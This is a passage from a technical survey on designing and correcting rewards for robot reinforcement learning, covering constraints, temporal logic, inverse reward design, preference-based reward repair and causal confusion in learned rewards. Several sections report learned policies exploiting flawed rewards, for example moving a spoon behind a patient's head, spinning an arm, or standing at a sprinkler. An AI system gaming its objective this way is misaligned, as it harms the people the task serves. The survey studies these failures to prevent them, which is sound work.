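Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the task reward. To train a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from random poses, they stated the task as limits on its final pose and on falling. The policy trained on these limits stood up, while policies trained on five hand-written rewards did not. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that another hand-written reward might work. They then added limits on body contact, leg speed and final tilt, and the resulting policy stood up from all 19 poses they tried on the real robot.

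PPO with Lagrange multipliers failed to learn the task, but SAC with multipliers succeeded, as did a SAC variant that learns the whole distribution of returns. PPO with multipliers also failed on a pendulum when the limit applied only at the last time step, so limits on a final pose may give PPO too little to learn from. The off-policy SAC methods can handle changing multipliers because the replay buffer stores each constraint's value separately, which lets them apply the latest multipliers to old transitions.

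Results on robot arms are less encouraging. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, Lagrangian methods had the best safety record overall but struggled to earn reward on arms. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that none of the Lagrangian methods it tested converged on a Reacher task.

### Whether limits only move the problem

A designer who uses limits instead of weights still has to choose numbers, sometimes by trial and error. Kim and colleagues read the permitted joint speeds and torques from the robot's description file, but they chose the limit on foot slip after looking at training logs. A slip limit of 0.2 metres per second is still easier to interpret than a penalty weight of 1,000, which has meaning only relative to the other weights. The limit means the same thing whatever else is in the reward, and a colleague can check it by measuring distance and time.

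Kim and colleagues also recorded how they corrected a robot that hit its body on the ground, slipped and used the wrong gait. They needed nine rounds of training with penalties and three with limits. They did the tuning themselves and knew which approach they favoured, so these counts are only an illustration.

If the arm needs 2 newton metres just to hold itself up and the limit is 1, no useful policy can meet the limit. The multiplier then keeps rising, and eventually the task reward hardly counts. A very strict limit can have a similar effect even when it is achievable. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the usual cost limit on a set of navigation tasks from 25 to 0, and the Lagrangian methods no longer reached a reasonable reward.

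The designer may also limit the wrong statistic. An arm that applies 2 newton metres of torque for nine steps and 12 for the tenth averages exactly 3, but the peak might burn out the motor. In one driving task in *Saute RL*, two Lagrangian methods had average costs of about 14 and 17 per episode, yet a tenth of their episodes had costs of roughly 50 or more. Some goals can't be written as limits. Ishihara and colleagues note that "walk as fast as possible" has no natural limit and still needs a reward.

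Finally, limits don't help with anything the designer forgot to limit. The itch-scratching policy that pressed far too hard on a simulated patient would have violated any sensible force limit, but the designer would have had to specify one.

### Turning a sequence of goals into rewards

Some instructions concern order rather than amounts. Take "reach A, then B, and never touch C". Temporal logic, which adds operators such as "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, can express this as

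$$(\neg c)\;\mathsf{U}\;\big(a \wedge ((\neg c)\;\mathsf{U}\;b)\big)$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ mean that the gripper is touching A, B or C, $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The gripper must avoid C until it touches A, and from then on must avoid C until it touches B. Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. Attaching a reward to each move turns the automaton into a reward machine.

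| Current stage | Touches A | Touches B | Touches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to "A reached", +1 | Stay, 0 | Fail, 0 |
| A reached | Stay, 0 | Finish, +1 | Fail, 0 |

Touching B earns a point only after touching A, so the policy must observe the current stage as well as the robot's state. The reward is static, like the earlier one for opening a drawer and taking out a cup.

The automaton checks only the conditions written in the formula. If the designer writes "reach the cup, then the shelf" and forgets to say that the gripper must be holding the cup, an empty gripper can complete the task by touching the cup and then the shelf.

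### Raising the reward for stages the agent hasn't reached

A correct formula can still produce a reward whose best policy doesn't finish the task. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) gives an example in which an agent on a grid must collect an orange flag and a blue one, in either order. Each flag earns 1 point and $\gamma = 0.9$. One policy reaches the blue flag in 10 steps but runs out of time before reaching the orange one, for a return of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. Another collects the orange flag at step 16 and the blue one at step 20, for a lower return of $0.9^{15} + 0.9^{19} \approx 0.34$.

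Their remedy assigns every stage a distance from completion, here 2, 1 and 0, and rewards each reduction in distance. After a set number of episodes, the system measures the success rate. If it is below a chosen threshold, the system adds a constant to the distance of the most advanced stage the agent has reached and of all stages farther from completion, so the agent earns much more for reaching the next stage. With a constant of 100, the second flag is worth 101 points. The return for collecting both flags rises to 13.85, while the return for only the blue one stays at 0.39. These revisions make the reward dynamic in Bahrpeyma's sense.

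Kwon and colleagues proved that, with a large enough constant, a finite number of revisions produces a reward whose best policy gets as far as any policy can. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each revised reward. It also counts a stage as reached if the policy has any chance of getting there, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish reliably.

In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, the adaptive rewards generally beat earlier reward-machine methods, but they had no clear advantage in continuous control. The only task with continuous actions was HalfCheetah, where the robot had to pass five locations in a row. Over ten trials per method, a fixed reward of 1 point per location did about as well as the adaptive rewards, both with PPO and with two other learning algorithms. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this is because the evenly spaced locations made every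 stage about equally hard. A task with one very difficult stage would be a better test.

### A graded score for continuous signals

An automaton records only whether the gripper touched A, so an arm that misses by a millimetre gets no more reward than one that misses by a metre. Signal temporal logic replaces true and false with a number called robustness, which is positive if the robot satisfied the formula and negative if it did not. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the rules for computing it. A condition of the form $f(x) \ge \mu$ has robustness $f(x) - \mu$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" therefore takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

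Suppose the gripper must at some point come within 2 cm of A and must always stay at least 5 cm from C.

| Path | Closest to A | Score for A | Closest to C | Score for C | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 cm | 1 | 8 cm | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 cm | 1.5 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| Third | 6 cm | −4 | 10 cm | 5 | −4 |

The third path fails by more than the second, so the score gives the agent a direction for improvement, which a success flag would not. But because "and" takes the smaller score, an agent on the second path gains nothing by moving closer to A. The weighting problem also returns when the formula mixes units. If it includes a torque limit, the designer must decide how many centimetres count as one newton metre.

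The agent also needs rewards during the episode, but the final score depends on the whole episode. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) therefore computes the range of final scores still possible at each moment. For example, if the gripper has come within 4 cm of C, the final score can't be above −1.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Limits and formulas correct a reward only where the designer has noticed a gap. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposed a method for unnoticed gaps. The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environment it was written for, and leaves the agent uncertain about what the designer wants beyond that.

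Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $\tilde M$ the environment they had in mind, and $w^*$ the unknown true weights. The method assumes that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in $\tilde M$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible $w^*$ is then

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\; P(w^*)$$

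The expectation is the true return of a robot that follows the written reward in $\tilde M$, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of its trajectory $\xi$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably designers choose well. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, and $P(w^*)$ is the probability of $w^*$ before seeing the written reward.

Suppose an arm carries open paint cans across a workshop, and its written reward only penalises long routes. The direct route passes over a toolbox, and a detour costs 2 points. Carrying paint over the toolbox might truly cost 10 points or nothing, with equal prior probability. Take $\beta = 0.5$. If the toolbox mattered, a designer would leave out the penalty with probability

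$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.02$$

If the toolbox didn't matter, the designer would leave it out with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Since the designer did leave it out, the probability that the toolbox matters falls from 50% to about 2%.

Now the arm moves to an office, where a laptop lies on the direct route. The workshop had no laptop, so a penalty for passing over one would have made no difference there. The lack of such a penalty in the written reward is therefore no evidence about whether the laptop matters, and the probability that it does stays at 50%. The expected penalty for passing over it is 5 points, more than the 2 points lost by a detour, so the arm goes around. An agent that took the written reward literally would have carried the paint straight over the laptop.

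*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments, with the designer writing a separate reward for each. If the designer had also written a reward for a second office and included a laptop penalty, the probability that laptops matter would rise to about 79%.

The inference fails if the designer made a mistake in the original environment. If the designer forgot about the toolbox, the arm would assign a 98% probability that dripping paint on it is fine. Such mistakes are common, as the experts in Booth and colleagues' study showed. A lower $\beta$ allows for more mistakes but also makes the written reward less informative. The method also needs a list of features that might matter, and if laptops aren't on the list, it can't represent uncertainty about them.

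Researchers have hardly tested inverse reward design on continuous-control policies trained with PPO or SAC. This is probably because computing $\tilde Z$ requires predicting how the robot would behave under every reward the designer might have written. A planner can do this quickly in a small environment, but a learned policy would have to be trained separately for each reward.

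## Correcting a reward from data

Anyone who sees automated cars parked on an on-ramp can tell that something has gone wrong, but may not know what to add to the reward to get them moving. Data-driven corrections start from such judgements, or from records of what happened, and fit the missing part. One common approach is additive repair, which keeps the designer's proxy $\hat r$ and learns a correction $g$:

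$$r(s,a,s') = \hat r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Some $g$ always satisfies this equation, since $g$ can be any difference between the two rewards. The approach saves effort only if the proxy is right about most transitions. In that case $g$ is close to zero nearly everywhere and should take fewer examples to learn than a whole reward.

### One round of Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their version Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It needs a proxy, a reference policy and someone to compare trajectories. In the traffic task, one round goes as follows:

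1. PPO trains a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the proxy itself.
2. The trained policy and the reference policy each drive 19 episodes.
3. A judge compares every episode from one policy with every episode from the other, which gives $19 \times 19 = 361$ preferences.
4. The program sorts all preferences collected so far into pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly, $\mathcal D^+$, and pairs that it ranks wrongly, $\mathcal D^-$.
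5. A freshly initialised network learns $g$ from all of these preferences, and the next round trains on $\hat r + g$.

The network minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r+g) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\underset{\mathcal D^+}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right] \;+\; \lambda_2\,\underset{\mathcal D^-}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of the correction over a trajectory, and $\tau_{\text{better}}$ is the trajectory that the judge preferred.

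The first part is the standard Bradley–Terry penalty, which makes the repaired reward fit the preferences. On its own, it could also change rewards that were already right. The second part discourages this by keeping the correction near zero on both trajectories of any pair that the proxy ranked correctly. The third part keeps the correction near zero on the better trajectory of a misranked pair, so the network has to fix the ranking by lowering the reward of the worse one. In the experiments, the second and third parts are each weighted by 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs. These weights shrink as such pairs accumulate, so the first part eventually outweighs the other two.

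### A misranked pair

Suppose the proxy for a robot arm gives a return of 10 for hovering near the target, 8 for reaching it quickly and 6 for reaching it slowly. The trained policy hovers, the reference policy reaches the target slowly, and nobody has seen the arm reach it quickly. The judge prefers the slow reach to hovering. Under the proxy, this choice had a probability of $1/(1+e^{4})$, or about 2%. Suppose also that the fit stops when the probability reaches 88%, which requires the slow reach to score 2 points more than hovering.

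| Behaviour | Proxy | After the ordinary loss | After the three-part loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover (trained policy) | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reach slowly (reference policy) | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Reach quickly (not yet tried) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The ordinary loss depends only on the difference between the two returns, so it pushes them in opposite directions by equal amounts. The slow reach ends up with the highest return, and the next policy copies the reference policy. With the three-part loss, only the return for hovering changes. Reaching quickly now has the highest return, so the next policy tries it. One comparison is enough to find the better behaviour in this example, which assumes that training does not change the return the network gives to the untried behaviour. With a real network, this is only approximately true.

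Lowering the reward for the bad trajectory makes sense if the proxy's errors mostly consist of assigning too much reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve such errors. When the proxy assigns too little reward, the correction can stop improving the policy. Suppose the arm could also reach the target quickly without brushing against the table, which is truly best but has a proxy return of only 5. After the first repair, the policy reaches the target quickly while brushing against the table, and it beats the reference policy in every comparison. The proxy already ranks those pairs correctly, so the second part of the loss holds the correction at zero, and the arm never tries the movement that avoids the table.

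### Tests against other repairs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, and on a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. A sprinkler there makes every tomato look watered, so the proxy rewards standing at the sprinkler. They rescaled the true return so that the reference policy scores 0 and PPO trained on the true reward scores 1. The alternatives were:

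- learning the whole reward from preferences, using the pairs on which five reward networks disagree most;
- learning $g$ with the ordinary loss, as residual reward models do;
- keeping the proxy unchanged and adding the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues;
- combining that penalty with either kind of reward learning.

After two repairs, PBRR did better over three random seeds than every alternative in all tasks except traffic, where learning the whole reward from preferences did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat them all in all four tasks. It was also steadier in the traffic, pandemic and grid-world tasks, where the other methods' scores often fell after new preferences arrived. This steadiness matters as much as the average score, because a designer without access to the true reward couldn't tell a good round from a bad one.

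A later rerun brought the number of seeds to nine. In every task except traffic, PBRR beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. That is a lenient test, because each round is another chance for a lucky result. But from the second round of preferences onwards, PBRR's typical score was at least as high as every alternative's in every round of every task, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

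The occupancy penalty had an advantage in the comparison because the experimenters chose its form and strength using the true reward. They also tuned the learning settings of all the reward-learning methods on comparisons that included a policy trained on the true reward. A designer who needed PBRR wouldn't have such a policy.

The preferences were all simulated, with 361 per round in the traffic and grid-world tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The simulated judge compared whole episodes, except in the insulin task, where it compared clips that each covered almost a week. Real people would probably make more mistakes than the simulated judge in these comparisons. In the grid world, PBRR did no worse with slightly more label noise, but it did worse when the noise doubled. Doubling the noise means that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time would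 be labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

### What PBRR depends on

Both the comparisons with the reference policy and the three-part loss contribute to PBRR's performance. With the ordinary loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower in all four tasks. Giving the three-part loss to the other repair methods didn't make them as efficient as PBRR, except in the traffic task. Removing only one of the loss's two extra parts made less difference, and hurt performance only in the pandemic task, where the second part mattered more, and in the insulin task, where the third did.

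The reference policy doesn't have to be good. A randomly initialised policy worked about as well as the usual one, apparently because the judge only needs to see behaviour that differs from the trained policy's. The proxy does have to contain some information about the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random network, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance even in the grid world.

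They also trained new policies on the finished rewards, for longer than during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. This is probably because the judge had only evaluated policies trained for the original number of steps, so the correction doesn't cover behavior that a policy learns later. They recommend training the final policy for as many steps as the repair used, which works but treats the training length as part of the reward.

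One theorem limits PBRR's cumulative regret, the total return lost by trying policies worse than the best one, to growth of roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. It requires returns to be linear in known features and the algorithm to compare a different pair of policies whenever the usual pair would be too uninformative. Finding such a pair is impractical with neural-network rewards, so the main experiments leave this step out and the theorem doesn't cover them.

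A second theorem, which doesn't need that step, guarantees that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee is very weak if the reference policy is random. The theorem also assumes error-free labels based on how much worse each action is than the best one, while the experiments used noisy labels based on returns.

### Residual reward models

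In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) developed a similar repair for robots, with more varied knowledge in the starting reward, which they call the prior. The prior can be a hand-written distance, code written by GPT-5, or a reward learned from 50 demonstrations. The correction is a network that takes the state, the action and the prior's value and outputs a value between $-1$ and 1. SAC trains the policy. After every update to the correction, the system recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer, which avoids the stale rewards described earlier.

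The bound on the correction keeps it from overwhelming the prior, but it also limits which errors preferences can fix. The correction can change the difference in reward between any two steps by at most 2 points. If a prior gives 3 points more for hovering than for moving to the target, feedback can't reverse that. Cao and colleagues reduce the risk by scaling down any prior whose values vary widely.

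They compared their method with PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from preferences, on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each. All three kinds of prior improved on PEBBLE. In an ablation, SAC trained on the priors alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. Even a prior with its sign reversed led to 100% success, because the network could learn that the preferred behaviour had low prior values.

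GPT-5's reward for a two-legged walker has the kind of mistake a correction needs to fix. It adds separate terms for speed, upright posture and height, so a robot that stands still at the right height earns about half the maximum. The simulator's own reward multiplies posture by speed, so standing still earns much less.

A prior also helps when some of the preferences are wrong. The table shows success rates at pressing a button after a fixed amount of training:

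| Starting reward | 10% wrong labels | 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (preferences only) | 16% | 2% |
| Hand-written distance | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5's code | 91% | 49% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 47% | 29% |

The reward learned from demonstrations was the weakest of the three, probably because it gives little guidance in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

Five volunteers supplied 400 preferences for a window-opening task, and the repaired reward again led to faster learning than PEBBLE. The screen displayed each clip's cumulative reward above it, so the preferences weren't purely human judgements. Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation with simulated preferences and ran them on a real Franka arm. After 600,000 training steps, their policy picked up a block and carried it to a goal in 85% of attempts, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. Their prior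 for this task was only the distance from hand to block. On an easier pushing task, their policy succeeded in 95% of attempts after 800,000 steps, compared with 90% for PEBBLE's.

Residual reward models did much worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them as a baseline. In the tomato grid, for example, the policy walked straight to the sprinkler, so the pairs of trajectories differed mainly in how many tomatoes it passed on the way. The correction learned to reward those few tomatoes, and the next policy stayed in the same corner. The sprinkler leads the agent away from useful behaviour, whereas a prior such as the distance from hand to block leads a robot towards it. The baseline also kept the bound of 1 point per step, which may have been too tight for some of the proxies.

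### Adding explanations to the feedback

A preference between two trajectories doesn't show what was wrong with the worse one. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces ITERS, which collects this information directly from the user. The user watches the best episodes of a partly trained agent, marks a stretch of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong by selecting a feature, selecting the actions or writing a short rule. If a car changes lanes too often, for example, the user marks five steps and selects the car's sideways position as the reason.

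ITERS then makes 10,000 copies of the marked stretch, keeping the sideways position almost unchanged and randomising everything else. A network learns from these copies to predict how often the user has marked similar behaviour, and the agent receives a penalty proportional to this prediction.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this with simulated users and three seeds per setting. On average, the agent needed 3 marks to stop spinning on the spot in a grid world, 4.34 to stop ordering stock too often, and 123.33 to stop changing lanes too often on a simulated motorway. The strength of the penalty had to suit the task. On the motorway, two of the three strengths they tried did not reduce the lane changes within 50 rounds.

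These tests provide little evidence about continuous control, since all the actions were discrete and ITERS was not compared with another method. The small numbers of marks also depend on very precise explanations. In the stock task, the simulated user supplied the rule "more than five orders in a week". Someone who can state that rule could write it into the reward directly and skip the 10,000 copies. ITERS seems more useful when, as in the motorway task, the user knows which variable matters but not how to turn it into a penalty.

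### Repairing noisy reward readings

Sometimes the reward formula is right but the agent receives faulty readings of the reward, for instance because a sensor sometimes fails. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, model this by dividing the range of rewards into equal intervals. With some probability, a reading moves to a different interval but keeps the same position within it.

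Their method trains a network, the distributional reward critic, to predict which interval a reading will fall in, given the state, the action and the next state. If $\tilde r$ is the reading, $\tilde y$ the interval it fell in, $\hat y$ the interval that the network considers most likely and $\ell$ the width of an interval, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \tilde r + (\hat y - \tilde y)\,\ell$$

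If rewards range from 0 to 10 and are divided into five equal intervals, numbered 0 to 4, each interval has width $\ell = 2$. Suppose a movement's true reward is 7.3, in interval 3, but the sensor reports 1.3, in interval 0. Similar movements have usually produced readings in interval 3, so the critic predicts that interval and the corrected reward is $1.3 + 3 \times 2 = 7.3$, which matches the true reward. If the critic wrongly used four intervals of width 2.5, it would predict interval 2, and the corrected reward would be $1.3 + 2 \times 2.5 = 6.3$. A second version of the method therefore trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and picks one based on how prediction loss changes with that number.

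The network's loss gives extra weight to predictions that miss by many intervals. An untrained HalfCheetah rarely earns high rewards, and a network trained with an ordinary classification loss tends to assign them to the most common interval. With the extra weight, the average return on HalfCheetah under noise rose from 852 to 2,127.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 48 combinations of robot, noise level and number of intervals, with 50 seeds each. Both versions came first, or within 5% of first, in 44 of them, while the best earlier method did so in 11 or 12. This noise has exactly the form the method assumes, so other kinds of noise are a fairer test. On those, the second version came first or close to first in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 7 for the best earlier method. With clean rewards, it did about as well as plain PPO.

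The method has a clear breaking point. These are the average true returns on HalfCheetah:

| Faulty readings | Intervals | PPO | Critic told the intervals | Critic that infers them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 821 | 2,155 | 2,392 |
| 50% | 16 | 834 | 2,345 | 2,496 |
| 70% | 6 | −99 | −3 | 540 |
| 70% | 16 | 165 | 2,250 | 2,054 |

The correction works only if the true interval is the most common reading. When 70% of readings jump to other intervals, 30% still fall in the true one. With 16 intervals, the others receive less than 5% each on average, too little to overtake it. With six, they average 14%, and an uneven split can easily put one of them above 30%.

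For the same reason, the critic can't correct a misspecified reward. If the formula rewards hovering every time, the wrong reward is also the most common one, and the critic learns to reproduce it.

### Turning success records into a dense reward

A success flag is faithful but sparse. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, fill in the steps before success by using the agent's own record of successes and failures. At step $h$ of an episode, the agent receives

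$$r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\left(\log\frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right)$$

where $r^{\text{out}}$ is the success flag, $w_h^+$ is how often successful episodes contained this state and action at step $h$, and $w_h^-$ is the same for failed ones. Clipping keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If an arm is pulling a drawer handle at step 50 in 20% of successful episodes and 5% of failed ones, the logarithm is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. If it is reaching for the wrong object in 1% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is about $-2.3$. With continuous states, a discriminator estimates the ratio, as in ORPO.

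Tsao and colleagues proved that this term leaves the best policy unchanged in a deterministic environment, even though it isn't a potential. They take a failing path and find the last step it shares with a recorded success. Every later step on the failing path earns the minimum, $-\beta$. The agent could instead have followed the recorded success from that point, since the same actions lead to the same states. Each of those steps earns at least $-\beta$, and the success flag adds 1. If the failing path never matches a recorded success, it earns the minimum at every step, so any path that succeeds is better. A failing path therefore can't be optimal if success was possible.

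The proof relies on counting states separately at each time step, but the experiments used one discriminator for all steps. With a shared discriminator, an arm might collect a bonus by staying where successful episodes usually pass, although its failures would shrink the bonus, as they do with the success-rate bonus described earlier.

Most of the tests started from robot policies that already succeeded occasionally. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, policies learned faster and reached higher final success with the dense reward than with the success flag alone or other shaping methods, including that success-rate bonus. Training $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot policy, to 90% success took about half as many steps with the dense reward. A real WidowX arm trained with the dense reward exceeded 80% success on three tasks, two of which it failed to learn from the success flag alone.

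When the agent instead learned from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the method did no better than GAIL, an older method that rewards similarity to demonstrations and ignores the success flag. The agent failed at first, so both methods were contrasting demonstrations with failures on largely the same data. The failures do carry information, because learning slowed when Tsao and colleagues mixed successful episodes into the record of failures. The method still needs some successes or demonstrations to imitate.

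### Data compared with stated knowledge

Most of the evidence favours combining a prior reward with preferences. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, a prior with a learned correction did better than either the prior or the preferences alone. PBRR needs an informative proxy reward, but it usually learns from fewer preferences than methods that start without one. A rough reward gets the robot close to doing the task, so people only have to correct what it still does wrong.

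Few studies directly compare rewards based on data with rewards based on prior knowledge. Tsao and colleagues did so on the kitchen tasks. They compared their reward, which was based on a record of the robot's successes and failures, with progress estimates from a vision-language model that had general knowledge but no training on the robot's own attempts. Their reward worked better. However, the comparison tested only one model's judgement of video, and an engineer who knows the robot might do better than the model.

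Nobody has compared writing penalties or limits with labeling trajectories when the same people spend the same number of hours on each, and this is the experiment that would help designers most. Once someone has seen a car parked on the ramp, a penalty for standing still there takes one line of code, whereas PBRR requires 361 comparisons in its first round and trains a new policy in every round. The penalty might well fix the problem in an afternoon, or the cars might learn to creep along the ramp at walking pace, and the engineer would have to write another penalty.

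The labelling might also take less effort than answering 361 separate comparisons, because they involve only 38 episodes, which a person could rank directly. PBRR's experiments didn't test this, and a single ranking contains less independent information than 361 separate noisy answers.

The two kinds of correction also fail differently after training. An engineer can read a written force limit, and it applies to whatever the policy does later. PBRR's correction for the insulin task is a network with more than a million weights. An engineer could list the transitions that it penalizes most and check whether they look bad, but this would not show how it handles situations missing from the training data. The insulin reward went wrong under longer training, and its designer might not have noticed without the true reward to compare against.

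## Separating causes from correlates in a learned reward

A reward fitted to people's choices can predict new choices almost perfectly and still train a useless policy. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the first systematic study of the problem. For each task, they recorded 324 trajectories of varying quality from policies that had been trained on the true reward and then made to act randomly part of the time. A program chose the trajectory with the higher true return in every pair, and a network learned a reward from the resulting 52,326 preferences.

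| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learning algorithm successfully optimized the learned reward in all three tasks, so poor training doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward had a return of 277 under that reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward had only 124. The other two tasks show the same reversal.

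### A spoon behind the head

The feeding reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth. In the recordings, the spoon almost always approaches from in front of the face, so the network could do nearly as well with the signed difference in position, which is negative in front of the mouth and positive beyond it. In a simplified version with one dimension and one point per centimetre:

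| Spoon position | Signed difference | Reward for distance | Reward for signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm beyond | +20 | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree on every position the recordings cover and differ only beyond the mouth. A policy trained on the signed difference moves the spoon past the mouth because the reward keeps rising there. In the simulated task, the robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head.

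In Reacher, the problem came from distractors, inputs that play no part in the true reward. Fast joint movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. If that weight were 0.02 points per radian per second, moving at 10 radians per second would add 0.2 points a step and rarely change a ranking, but spinning at 200 would add 4 points a step, far more than the arm would lose by missing a target a few tenths of a metre away. The trained arm did fold up and spin. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from the network's input, performance improved drastically, and it fell almost linearly with the number they left in. Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth does affect the true reward and the network had learned the wrong function of it.

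The itch-scratching reward failed even without distractors and with error-free labels. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network had the inputs needed to check these conditions but couldn't combine them. Performance rose sharply once the network received an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

Other checks and remedies also worked poorly. With slightly noisy labels in the feeding task, the learned reward was closer to the true one by EPIC distance on the recorded states (0.136, against 0.165 with perfect labels) but further away on the states that the policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). A designer who measured only on the recorded states would have chosen the wrong reward. A penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour made the results worse because the agent learned to exploit it. The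 discriminator that computed this penalty stayed frozen during training, whereas ORPO retrains its discriminator every round. The policies were also poor after 50 rounds of adding preferences about the latest policy's behaviour. This is surprising because a similar loop worked well in Preference-Based Reward Repair, although that method starts from an informative proxy and uses a different loss.

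### Adding a reason to each preference

Suppose every comparison pairs a clip of an arm picking up a large red cube with one of it picking up a small blue cube, and people always prefer the clip with the large red cube. Size and colour explain the choices equally well, and more comparisons like these can't separate them. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks like this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* and then swapped the colours. On the picking task, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward ranked 98% of pairs correctly before the swap and 54% after. When the reward used camera images as input, accuracy after the swap was 17%, so it usually ranked the small red cube higher.

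Their remedy attaches a short reason to each preference, here "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector $\phi$, and the reward is $\phi^\top\theta$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

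Training pushes $\phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ to predict the preference by itself. The stricter of two versions also pushes $\phi_\perp^\top\theta$ to be equal for both trajectories. For example, let the reason be $\psi = (1,0)$ and the reward weights be $\theta = (1,1)$. If the large red cube has features $\phi = (3,2)$ and the small blue one has $\phi = (1,0)$, their rewards are 5 and 1. Of the 4-point gap, 2 points lie along the reason and 2 in the remainder. An ordinary loss is the same however the gap is split, but the stricter version penalises the part in the remainder until the reason accounts for the whole gap.

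The formula doesn't require the first direction to represent size, so with a single task the network could store colour there and still achieve a low loss. Adding a second task resolves the ambiguity. The larger cube is red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, but the reason is the same in both, so only size fits the shared direction. After the colour swap, the reward trained with reasons ranked 82% of the picking pairs correctly, against 60% for one trained on the same two tasks without them. Supplying reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still gave 78%. The results are averages over three seeds. A program wrote both the preferences and the reasons, so the results don't show how well the method works with vague or mistaken explanations. With four tasks, reasons lowered accuracy on one of them from 91% to 86%.

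Often the recordings already exist and nobody can collect more. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied this case in six small grid worlds. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Since recorded agents tend to stop at the goal, calm water predicts success, and a learned reward may favor standing still anywhere. Their method picks the recordings whose rank would be most informative about the reward and sorts them into one complete order. Inserting a recording into a sorted list of 31 takes about five comparisons and implies 31 preferences. In a task with lava, their method had an average return of 17.7, against 8.7 for standard preference learning, mainly because fewer of its five runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical support is modest,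 and the actions are discrete.

### Logs from an operator who could sense more

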